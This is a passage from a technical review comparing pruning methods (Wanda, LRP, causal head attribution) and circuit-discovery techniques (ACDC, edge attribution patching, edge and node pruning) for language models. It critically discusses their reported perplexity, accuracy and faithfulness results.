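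LRP can overtake Wanda with more data, but on TinyLlama the 0.17 improvement in perplexity hardly justifies the extra time and memory. LRP reached a perplexity of 11.35 with 8,192 samples. Scoring them takes more than 11 hours at about five seconds each, while Wanda scores its 128 samples in about two minutes at one second each. LRP also needs about 60 GB of graphics memory for one sample on this small model, compared with 5 GB for Wanda.

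Wanda is so hard to beat here because its score measures exactly how much removing a single weight changes the output of that weight's projection. Removing the weight wᵢⱼ alone changes output i by wᵢⱼxⱼ at each token. The squares of these changes, summed over all calibration tokens, equal wᵢⱼ²‖xⱼ‖², which is the square of Wanda's score. The score leaves out interactions between weights and effects later in the network, but a model for general use needs most of what each projection computes, so keeping every projection's output close to the original is a reasonable goal when we don't know which outputs users will need.

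Many pruning methods state this goal explicitly. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, give it as

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the original matrix, Ŵ is the pruned one, which may have only a fixed number of nonzero weights, and X holds the calibration inputs. The method solves this separately for each layer and never looks at the model's final output.

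Ranking within rows also removes much of attribution's advantage, since information about the rest of the network helps mainly when comparing different rows. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues ranked within rows, following earlier work in which this gave the best results for Wanda. In their circuit experiments, LRP did better with a single ranking across the model, but they left other ranking schemes for compression to future work.

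The last reason is sampling noise. Wanda's scores had nearly the same distribution whether the researchers computed them from one sample or 128, while LRP's varied much more. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) suggests that Wanda succeeds because it protects the weights attached to certain activation dimensions that are consistently much larger than the rest in language models. This is consistent with Wanda's stable scores, since a few samples are enough to find dimensions that are large on every text. LRP's scores depend on the predictions in each sample, and their signs can cancel in the average.

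None of these results hold for larger units. When Eswar and colleagues ranked whole rows across the model, pruning with their version of Wanda gave a perplexity of 360,083, compared with 830 for LRP.

There is also evidence that gradients can improve general compression when the compression is severe. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, studied quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits instead of deleting it. They kept about 0.35% of the weights in full 16-bit form and reduced the others to two or three bits. To choose which weights to keep, they used

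|w| · |∂L/∂w| · |Q(w) − w|

where Q(w) is the value of the weight after rounding. The first two factors form the Taylor score from the previous section, and the third measures how far rounding moves the weight. With general text for calibration and two-bit storage, the method beat the strongest alternative by 7.20 percentage points on the humanities part of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Picking out a tiny set of weights to protect is a different problem from discarding half of every row, and LRP's tendency to concentrate its scores on few weights may be an advantage there. General compression can thus do without attribution at moderate, row-wise sparsity, but it would be wrong to conclude that attribution never helps.

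### Why low perplexity does not guarantee accuracy

On Llama-3-8B, LRP matched Wanda's perplexity, but its task accuracy was about two percentage points lower. Perplexity and accuracy can diverge far more than this.

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) gives an extreme case in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Randomly removing half the experts from a Qwen model improved its perplexity on unseen code from 5.38 to 4.82, but the share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt fell by 57.9 percentage points. When the pruned model had to write whole programs, it collapsed into repetition.

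Perplexity misses this kind of failure because researchers measure it by giving the model the true preceding text at each position. When the model generates text, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Suppose pruning adds a 0.1% chance per token of an error from which the model can't recover. A 10-token answer avoids such an error 99% of the time, but a 1,000-token solution avoids one only 37% of the time. The average loss per token may barely change.

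For models that write out their reasoning, one such error is failing to stop. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) pruned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on the harder problems in MATH-500, a competition mathematics dataset. The share of outputs in which the reasoning never finished rose from 3% at 10% sparsity to 72% at 60%.

Accuracy can also mislead if the test is too easy. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B before and after removing half its weights with Wanda. The model answered the same questions in two formats, writing the answer in one and choosing from four options in the other. Among the questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model could still choose the right option but no longer write the answer for 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

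For these failures, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions, so pruning had lowered the answer's rank but not removed it. When Wen and colleagues drew ten random answers to each question instead of taking the most likely one, the correct answer appeared among them for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after. Accuracy on single written answers fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. All seven tasks in the LRP comparison have the model choose from given answers, so they probably understate the damage a user of the pruned models would notice.

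Pruning can also damage a model's knowledge. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites a benchmark on which every pruning method tested made models significantly worse at knowledge-heavy tasks at 25 to 30% sparsity, while perplexity hardly rose.

How closely perplexity and accuracy agree may depend on what the pruning method optimises. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compared seven ways of choosing layers to remove. When the objective was perplexity, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy in five of six settings, but only weakly (median correlation −0.27). When the objective was the margin by which the model preferred correct answers to wrong ones, higher perplexity tended to go with higher accuracy (median correlation +0.55). Seven methods are too few for firm conclusions, but these results make it unsafe to choose between pruned models on perplexity alone.

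### Pruning for one task

Attribution has a clearer purpose when the model has to keep only one ability. In *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2022) pruned T5-base, an older model already trained on all six of their test tasks, which included sentiment analysis and question answering. They scored each neuron by gradient times activation, using the probability of the correct answer as the target, and summed the scores over the task's examples. They then removed the same fraction of neurons from every layer, starting with the lowest-scoring.

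Pruning by attribution worked better than the alternatives in most cases. Ranking neurons by the size of their activations was hardly better than choosing at random, even though activation size is one of the two factors in Wanda's formula. A neuron can be very active on film reviews without affecting whether the model answers "positive" or "negative". Attribution scores also needed little data. For sentiment analysis, ten examples gave nearly the same results as the full set of 67,000.

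Yang and colleagues included a control that later studies often lack, repeating the scoring with randomly chosen wrong words as the target. If the method works by finding the neurons behind the correct answer, it should fail with these targets, but the wrong words sometimes did nearly as well. Some of the benefit must therefore come from information that gradients carry regardless of the target, such as which neurons affect the output at all.

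T5's answers to these tasks are a word or two long, so scoring the answer covers everything the model writes. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the choice of which text to score matters much more for them.

Lucas and colleagues showed this without using attribution. They pruned reasoning models with SparseGPT, which tries to preserve each layer's output, and changed only the calibration text. With half its weights removed, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 74.4% of MATH-500 when they calibrated on C4 and 81.2% when they used the text of mathematics problems. Adding the model's own reasoning about those problems raised the score to 90.0%, close to the unpruned model's 93.6%.

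The C4 version also took 135 minutes to complete the test, compared with 23 minutes for the unpruned model, because it produced much longer chains of reasoning. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) likewise found that a model's own reasoning made better calibration data than either general text or ready-made mathematical solutions. Comparing attribution with another method on reasoning tasks is fair only if both use the same calibration text.

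### Causal head scores for reasoning

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each attention head instead of estimating it. Their method, causal attribution pruning (CAP), has three steps.

1. Set the output of one head to zero, record how much the loss rises on a few hundred reasoning problems, and restore the head. Repeat this for every head. To limit the influence of outliers, split the problems into three or five subsets and take the median.
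2. Rescale the results to an importance factor between 1 for the least important head and 10 for the most important.
3. Multiply the magnitude of each weight by the factor of its head, rank all weights in the model together, and remove the lowest.

If Δ is the rise in loss, the factor is

I = 1 + 9 · (Δ − Δmin) / (Δmax − Δmin)

Suppose removing the most important head raises the loss by 1, removing another raises it by 0.1, and removing the least important doesn't change it. Their factors are 10, 1.9 and 1. A weight of 0.01 in the most important head scores 0.1, so it outranks a weight of 0.05 in the least important head, which scores 0.05. If a few heads matter far more than the others, as Sheth and colleagues found in Llama-3, most factors are near 1, and the method is close to ordinary magnitude pruning, except that it protects those few heads.

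CAP doesn't measure the MLPs. It gives each MLP weight the average factor of the heads in its layer, assuming that a layer with important heads also has an important MLP. In Llama-3-8B, the MLPs hold about four fifths of the weights that CAP ranks, so the causal measurements cover only a small part of the weights it removes.

The researchers compared CAP with Wanda on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multi-step yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). The next table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Wanda first and CAP second in each cell. The first three columns show accuracy in per cent.

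| Sparsity | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 6.23 |
| 10% | 59.5 / 71.5 | 65.0 / 65.5 | 68.7 / 74.2 | 8.37 / 8.44 |
| 20% | 72.1 / 65.4 | 60.5 / 63.1 | 43.9 / 70.8 | 8.70 / 9.57 |
| 50% | 1.7 / 0.5 | 51.7 / 6.9 | 8.5 / 30.1 | 55.6 / 428.2 |

At 10 and 20% sparsity, CAP was more accurate than Wanda in five of the six comparisons, with a 27-point lead on ARC-Challenge. Its perplexity was slightly worse, another case where the two measures conflict. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two methods were within 1.5 points at these sparsities. At 50% sparsity, CAP collapsed on Llama-3, which Sheth and colleagues blame on its crude treatment of the MLPs, but it beat Wanda on all three tests on Mistral.

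There are several reasons to doubt that causal scores explain the gains. The results have no error bars, and some move in the wrong direction. For example, Wanda's accuracy on GSM8K rises from 59.5% to 72.1% as sparsity increases from 10% to 20%. This unexplained 12.6-point rise is larger than four of CAP's five leads.

Some accuracies are also below chance, such as CAP's 6.9% on yes-or-no questions. The evaluation counts an answer only if the last line of the output has the required format, so a model that reasons well but formats its answer badly scores zero. Formatting may therefore explain part of the gap on ARC-Challenge.

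Wanda also did much worse here than in the LRP comparison, where it raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B to only 9.86 at 50% sparsity. Sheth and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Wanda's perplexity of 55.6 suggests that their baseline was weak.

The most useful comparison to add would be plain magnitude pruning, which is CAP with every factor set to 1. Another would be CAP with the factors shuffled among the heads. The experiment includes neither, so it can't separate the effect of the causal scores from that of the rest of the procedure.

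### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

Mishra asked the more basic question of which tokens the score should explain. He tested the final answer, which seems a natural choice because it decides whether the model is right. He used four Qwen2.5 models, two with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. At each size, one was an ordinary instruction-following model and the other was a distilled reasoning model, which its developers had trained on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The experiment is a warning about scoring the final answer. Mishra checked that neither Lucas and colleagues nor Sheth and colleagues do this, and he doesn't claim to have found an error in their methods.

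He scored each head by mean ablation, using three targets: the answer tokens with the model's reasoning present, the reasoning tokens, and the answer tokens with the reasoning removed.

The first target was saturated, meaning there was almost no loss left to explain. By the time the model gives its final answer, it has usually stated the answer in its reasoning and only has to copy it. Its average loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, equivalent to a probability above 99.6% per token. When Mishra removed the reasoning, this probability fell to between 19 and 29%. In the two distilled models, one head out of hundreds received at least 96% of the total score under the saturated target.

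Mishra then pruned each model separately by the answer ranking and the reasoning ranking, and tested the pruned models on GSM8K. He pruned using the number of heads at which he had found that accuracy halves. "Cost" in the table is the number of percentage points of accuracy lost by scoring answers instead of reasoning.

| Model | Top head's share of answer score | Cost | 95% interval | Repetitions |
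|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.260 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.969 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.598 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.996 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |

The two smaller models performed much worse with answer-based ranking in every repetition. Only 56 to 64% of their outputs contained an answer in a recognisable format, compared with more than 97% with reasoning-based ranking. Ranking heads by weight magnitude was worse still, leaving the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with an accuracy of about 1%.

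The 7-billion-parameter results are inconclusive. For the distilled model, the three repetitions gave −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 points, a spread too wide to establish a large effect or rule one out.

Saturation is well documented in all four models, but it may not cause the drop in performance. The third target, the answer without the reasoning, isn't saturated, yet pruning by it was just as bad, lowering performance by 27.6 points on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and 35.9 on the ordinary one. A simpler explanation is that the test requires the model to write a long chain of reasoning, and only the reasoning-token score measures which heads that text depends on.

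Mishra's own explanation for the damage also failed. Before running the test, he predicted that models whose answer score was more concentrated on one head would be damaged more, but the correlation across the four models was −0.80, in the opposite direction. Four points, two of them very uncertain, are too few to establish the reverse relationship, and he reports the question as open.

His evidence on perplexity is weaker than his summary suggests. He writes that perplexity "barely moves" when accuracy collapses, but on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, pruning by the answer ranking raised the average loss on reasoning tokens by 3.18, which multiplies perplexity by about 24. The two measures disagreed only on the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, where the accuracy difference is uncertain. There are still good reasons not to rely on perplexity, but they come more from the studies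 described earlier than from this one.

### How small a part can be measured

Mishra's second finding is that a single MLP neuron is usually too small a component for its removal to have a detectable effect. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, he measured how the loss on reasoning tokens changed when he removed neurons singly and in groups. To find the smallest effect he could detect, he made a sham change no larger than a rounding error, which moved the loss by about 0.0001. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, well below that limit.

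He then split the calibration set in half, ranked the neurons or groups on each half, and compared the rankings. For single neurons the rank correlation was 0.06, so the order was essentially noise. The correlation was 0.37 for groups of 30, 0.78 for groups of 100, and above 0.8 for larger groups. A head is much bigger than a neuron, and its effect is large enough to measure alone.

Mishra argues that the effects of single neurons cancel out. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, removing a whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the individual effects of its neurons summed to a negative number in all 50. These sums may be unreliable because the individual measurements are below the detection limit. If rounding errors push each measurement slightly downward, a hundred of them will add up to a consistently negative total even if the neurons have no real effect. The finding that rankings repeat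 only for groups of about 100 doesn't depend on this argument.

Wanda and LRP can rank single weights, which are smaller than neurons, and still produce usable models because a pruned model depends on the combined effect of removing millions of weights. The exact order of any two hardly matters. Errors in individual scores become a problem when a researcher wants to say that one particular neuron is responsible for something. Even if removing a neuron gives an accurate measurement of its tiny effect, an attribution score may estimate that effect poorly. Mishra's attribution-patching scores for neurons had a correlation of only 0.65 with the effects of actual removals, too low to pass the check he had set, so he reports neuron results only for groups.

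### Reasoning and general importance

Third, Mishra found no benefit from using contrastive scores to choose which components to protect during pruning. If some components serve reasoning in particular, these scores should identify them.

For heads, the contrastive ranking was too noisy to tell apart from the ordinary one, since the two differed about as much as contrastive rankings computed on different halves of the data. He then used a better-matched comparison text, the same reasoning with its tokens shuffled. The scores were now highly repeatable, but the contrastive ranking still had a correlation of 0.51 with ordinary importance, and the top-ranked heads overlapped slightly too much to meet the standard for separation he had set in advance.

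He removed the top 1% of neurons by each ranking. Removing those with the highest contrastive scores raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for those with the highest ordinary scores. Removing neurons by the ordinary ranking also did more damage at 5 and 10%. Removing random groups raised the loss by at most 0.085. Someone who wants to preserve reasoning should therefore protect the components with the highest ordinary scores.

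Contrastive scores may still be useful for editing. They rank shared components lower by design, so we should expect a smaller effect on reasoning. Mishra doesn't report how much each removal damaged ordinary text, which we would also need to know to judge whether the scores suit an edit.

Results from these four models generalise only to a limited extent. Saturation appeared in all four and has an obvious cause, so it probably occurs wherever a model states its answer before giving it. The loss of accuracy was found in two small models of one family on one mathematics test. The findings on neurons and contrastive scores also come from that family.

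In a preliminary test in Mishra's appendix, removing the single top-ranked head from the distilled 7-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 68.8% to 1.4%. Mishra also removed three randomly chosen heads from early layers, one at a time, and one of those removals cut accuracy by 45 points. A large drop at this scale is therefore not enough to show that a head is essential to reasoning. Because he tested only three controls and did not check whether the model could still write coherent text, Mishra draws no conclusion about what the top head does.

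## Extracting the circuit for one task

Researchers prune a model down to the circuit for one task to explain how it does that task, not to make it faster. Syed and colleagues note that every circuit-finding technique they tested makes the model slower to run. A good circuit is small enough to inspect and behaves like the full model on the task.

The usual test task is indirect object identification (IOI), which the earlier sentence about Anna and Tom illustrated. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the model should continue with "Juana". Researchers had already worked out by hand how GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, does this, and had assigned roles to 26 attention heads. Name mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition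 heads steer them away from the subject, which is the repeated name. Researchers can therefore check automatic methods against a known but imperfect answer.

### Edges and how to remove them

Most circuit methods remove edges, the connections between components. An edge is the part of a later component's input that one earlier component added to the residual stream. Removing an edge takes a head's output away from one later component but leaves it available to all the others, so a circuit made of edges shows where information goes as well as where it comes from.

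The number of edges depends on how finely the researcher divides the model, so counts from papers with different conventions aren't comparable. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) treats all the heads in a layer as sharing one input, which gives GPT-2 Small 2,041 edges. Bhaskar and colleagues give each head separate query, key and value inputs, and count 3.87 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code.

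To remove an edge, researchers usually apply activation patching to that edge alone, a procedure called interchange ablation. Each prompt has a corrupted partner, here a sentence of the same form with different names. The later component receives the earlier component's output from the corrupted run, and everything else stays the same. To run a circuit, researchers do this to every edge outside it.

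### Measuring faithfulness

Circuit faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run in this way, reproduces the full model's behaviour. One common measure puts the circuit on a scale between the fully corrupted model and the intact one. Chen and colleagues write it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything corrupted. Suppose the full model favours "Juana" by 4, the corrupted model favours "Kristi" by 2, and the circuit favours "Juana" by 2.5. The faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A circuit can also score above 1 if it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

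The other common measure is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions over the whole vocabulary. If the full model is certain of "Juana" and the circuit splits its probability equally between the two names, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. A higher value would mean that the circuit gives "Juana" a probability below one half.

### Greedy removal

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first widely used automatic method. It works as follows.

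1. Start with every edge in place, and choose a metric and a threshold.
2. Remove one edge, run the model, and measure how much the metric changes.
3. If the change is below the threshold, leave the edge out. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat with the next edge until none is left to test.

ACDC actually removes edges, so it avoids the approximation errors of attribution scores. But it needs a forward pass for each edge, which would mean 3.87 million passes per prompt for CodeLlama-13B. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the compute required as proportional to the number of edges, which grows roughly with the square of the number of components. This is more plausible than Syed and colleagues' description of it as exponential in the number of components.

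ACDC also tests edges one at a time, so small losses can add up. With a threshold of 0.01, a hundred removals that each worsen the metric by 0.009 together worsen it by 0.9. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and then must keep the other, so the circuit depends on the order of testing. If two edges cancel each other, removing either one alone worsens the metric, so ACDC keeps both even though they could be removed together.

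### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge at once using the attribution-patching estimate described earlier, instead of removing edges one at a time. The researcher then sorts the edges by average absolute score and keeps the top k.

In 2023, Syed and colleagues tested how well EAP recovered circuits that people had found by hand for three tasks. EAP outperformed ACDC on two of the tasks, but ACDC with KL divergence as its metric did better on the third. EAP's results were surprising because it only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes, and on one of these tasks the approximation was poor.

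However, overlap with a hand-made circuit is a weak test. Syed and colleagues point out that the hand-made circuits contain errors, and that most tasks have none to compare with. Overlap also gives every edge equal weight, so a circuit could contain 95% of the right edges and still fail completely because a missing edge carried the name to the output.

Bhaskar and colleagues measured faithfulness instead and found the opposite order. They used IOI sentences built from 30 templates, kept about 3.4% of the edges, and tested the circuits on 36,084 sentences not used in the search. Earlier studies had tested circuits on the same examples they used to find them. Each cell below gives the KL divergence and the search time on one H100 GPU.

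| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 / 5.2 hours | 0.88 / 11.3 hours | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 / 21 seconds | 3.66 / 43 seconds | 3.78 / 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 / 46 minutes | 0.22 / 49 minutes | 0.20 / 51 minutes |

EAP is by far the fastest on small datasets, but its divergence of 3.47 is equivalent to a circuit giving "Juana" a probability of 3% when the full model is certain of it. More examples didn't help, which suggests that the problem is in the scores and not sampling noise. ACDC is also worse than a coin toss at this size. The three methods were much closer on easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template or choosing between "he" and "she", so the early successes on simple data are weak evidence of how the methods perform on harder tasks.

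### Edge pruning with learned masks

Bhaskar and colleagues' own method, edge pruning, searches for all the edges of the circuit together. Every edge from component j to component i gets a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, and the input to component i becomes

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is the normal output of component j and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 removes it. The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the masks, to reduce the KL divergence from the full model while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target.

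During training, the method draws each mask's value at random from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1 and clips anything outside 0 to 1, so many masks are exactly 0 or 1. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns every mask into a yes-or-no decision. Bhaskar and colleagues found that masks on edges alone rarely reached high sparsity, so they also gave each component a mask that can switch off all its outgoing edges.

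Training the masks together can reveal when two edges are useful only as a pair, or when one makes another redundant. On IOI, edge pruning found a circuit as faithful as one from ACDC, with less than half as many edges. It also exactly recovered the known circuits of two tiny transformers that the researchers had compiled from short programs.

The main drawback of edge pruning is its memory use. An ordinary transformer adds each component's output to the residual stream and then discards it, but edge pruning has to store every output separately because each later component may receive a different mixture of them. Bhaskar and colleagues needed 32 H100 GPUs to prune CodeLlama-13B. They found a circuit of 1,041 edges, under 0.03% of the total, for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". The circuit answered 79.25% of the test questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full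 model.

The circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the questions, although these two figures make it look almost equivalent to the model. It therefore got some questions right that the model got wrong, and vice versa, which can't be seen from accuracy alone. The researchers add that even a circuit with perfect faithfulness may compute the model's outputs in a different way, and that they couldn't fully interpret a circuit with a thousand edges.

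### Attribution first, learned pruning second

Syed and colleagues had already found that running ACDC on the edges selected by EAP worked better than EAP alone. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) similarly combine EAP with edge pruning in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They first use EAP with a very low threshold to discard only the edges that look clearly unimportant. They then convert the remaining edges' scores into starting values for the masks and run edge pruning as usual.

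On IOI in GPT-2 Small, with about 94% of edges removed, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for edge pruning alone. Faithfulness was nearly the same, with KL divergences of 0.188 for the hybrid and 0.190 for edge pruning. EAP took four seconds, but its agreement with the hand-made circuit was 70%, compared with 76% for the hybrid and 77% for edge pruning.

More importantly, when Gu and colleagues used EAP alone to reach high sparsity, it dropped some of the S-inhibition heads, which the task depends on. The hybrid kept all four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer number, then head number). These heads work together, and each has a low score on its own. If they all contribute to the same signal, the other three may still carry it when one is removed, so removing any single head has little effect.

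Estimating the effect of each single removal more accurately would not solve this problem, because the true individual effects may also be small. The remedy is to keep low-scoring edges until a method can judge them together. Gu and colleagues tested one task on one model and did not tune the EAP threshold, so the right setting for a larger model is unknown. A threshold that is slightly too strict would remove the cooperating heads before learned pruning begins.

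Chen and colleagues try a cheaper correction. They don't prune heads or edges but features, the learned units of a replacement model known as a cross-layer transcoder, which is designed to be easier to interpret. For a feature a just below the cut-off and a feature b safely above it, they measure

synergy = m(a and b) − m(a) − m(b)

where m is now how much of the original behaviour comes back when only those features are active. If each feature alone restores 0.05 and the two together restore 0.4, the synergy is 0.3. Features with high synergy move up the ranking. To limit the number of runs, Chen and colleagues test each borderline feature with only eight partners.

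Accounting for cooperation between features lowered the KL divergence on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B from 1.33 to 1.22 for circuits of 50 features, but made no difference for circuits of 200. Cooperation matters most when the circuit must be very small, because a larger circuit already includes the borderline features.

### Circuits of neurons and weights

An edge between two large components doesn't show which part of either component the task depends on. Using edges between neurons is impractical, since the number of edges grows with the square of the number of units. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) therefore returns to masking components, but at several sizes in the same training run. It masks whole attention and MLP sublayers, single heads and single neurons, and switching off a sublayer also switches off everything inside it.

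The training rewards a small KL divergence, a clear preference for the right answer and few active components. As in edge pruning, the method replaces a masked component's output with its corrupted output, but it does not need to store separate streams for every reader. It uses 3 to 11 times less memory than earlier methods, and Haider and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with one 40 GB GPU.

For IOI in GPT-2, Haider and colleagues' method removed half the MLPs, 76% of the heads and 74% of the neurons in the first MLP projection, with an accuracy of 95.8%. Edge pruning removed no MLP completely, because each one kept at least one edge. A circuit can therefore have very few edges and still run through most of the model. Haider and colleagues' circuit identifies which neurons are active, but not which connections between them matter.

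Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues scored individual MLP weights in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on six separate sets of 128 IOI sentences. They then set a growing share of the weights to zero, starting with the lowest-scoring, and measured accuracy. LRP and Wanda both gave much smaller circuits than plain gradients or activation size, and LRP's were consistently the smallest. Removing whole neurons or heads left larger circuits than removing individual weights.

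LRP beats Wanda at extracting a circuit, although Wanda did better at general compression. Each method was tested with the setting that suited it better, which was a ranking across the whole model for LRP and a ranking within each row for Wanda. A circuit may need much more of some rows and layers than others, and a ranking within rows can't allow for that.

They argue that these circuits are also independent of the input, whereas circuits built from activations, they say, depend on individual examples. The contrast is partly fair. A weight set to zero stays zero for every prompt, and the result is an ordinary model, while an edge circuit needs a corrupted version of each prompt it processes. But edge pruning also produces one fixed list of edges, which Bhaskar and colleagues tested on thousands of new sentences. The weight-level test also covers only MLP weights and leaves attention unpruned,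 although the known mechanism for IOI in GPT-2 lies mainly in attention heads.

### How the metric and the ablation change the result

Haider and colleagues' comparison on IOI shows how much a ranking of methods can depend on the metric. DiscoGP, one of the methods they tested, learns masks for edges and individual weights together.

| Method | Heads removed | Logit difference (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Accuracy |
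|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 19% | −0.18 | 2.45 | 0% |
| Edge pruning | 43% | 3.62 | 0.17 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 59% | 8.75 | 6.69 | 93.1% |
| Node pruning | 76% | 5.01 | 0.47 | 95.8% |

DiscoGP is the best of the four by logit difference and the worst by KL divergence. Its circuit separates the two names very strongly, but its predictions over the whole vocabulary are very different from the original model's. The circuit might be acceptable to someone who wants a part of the model that solves IOI, but it is a poor description of what the model does. Edge pruning has the lowest divergence and node pruning has the highest accuracy, so their ranking also depends on the metric.

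KL divergence and normalised faithfulness can also disagree more subtly. For circuits of 50 features in Llama-3.2-1B, Chen and colleagues found almost identical KL divergences for their gradient score (1.33) and a version of RelP (1.32). Normalised faithfulness was 0.27 for the gradient score and 0.15 for the RelP version, although both values varied widely between prompts.

The type of ablation determines which components a circuit must contain. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream for every IOI sentence, and later layers need that vector. Interchange ablation replaces it with an identical one, so the head appears unnecessary and the circuit omits it. Zero ablation removes the vector and the model fails, so the circuit must include the head. Interchange ablation finds the components that distinguish "Juana" from "Kristi", and zero ablation also finds the others that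 the model needs to complete the sentence.

Haider and colleagues warn that training a mask with zeroed or averaged activations may produce a circuit that solves the task in a new way instead of the way the model normally does. Corrupted activations make such a circuit harder to find because they push the model towards the wrong name.

### Standing on a common benchmark

With so many choices, results from separate papers are difficult to compare. *MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes the models, tasks and measures. Its circuit track tests circuits of many sizes instead of one. As *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets out, the two scores are

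CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is lower for circuits that match the model. If faithfulness is 0.8 for half of the sizes and 1.2 for the other half, CPR is a perfect-looking 1.0, while CMD is 0.2 and records the mismatch.

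Both integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of k. Circuits with less than 5% of the edges therefore account for only a twentieth of the range, although most of the circuits described above are that small. A method could score well on the benchmark and still be mediocre at finding circuits small enough for a person to understand.

In the original comparison of April 2025, attribution and learned masks did better than the alternatives. Senthil Kumar reports that EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was generally the strongest method. A competition on the benchmark followed later that year. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective additions were combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry that averaged several versions of EAP and combined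 them with warm-started edge pruning. It reports that this entry had the best CPR and CMD on the public and private leaderboards.

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* added RelP, the LRP-based form of attribution patching, to the comparison, using the original benchmark paper's scores for the other methods. On Llama 3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. This shows that RelP improves on EAP-IG and other early methods, but the comparison didn't include the combined methods from the competition. Together, the results favour the same approach as Gu and colleagues' hybrid, starting with the best available attribution score and finishing with a joint search.

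### Retraining the model until the circuit is small

All the methods so far take the model as it is. Senthil Kumar's method, circuit condensation, trains the model in rounds so that one behaviour comes to depend on fewer edges.

1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring 30%, replacing their signals with corrupted ones.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's.
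4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

The third step trains the adapter to match the original model's full output distribution, because an adapter trained on the correct answers could relearn the task through the remaining edges.

Senthil Kumar tested four simple tasks, including IOI, on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights. The reduction ranges from about 18-fold for IOI to less than 3-fold for completing Python documentation.

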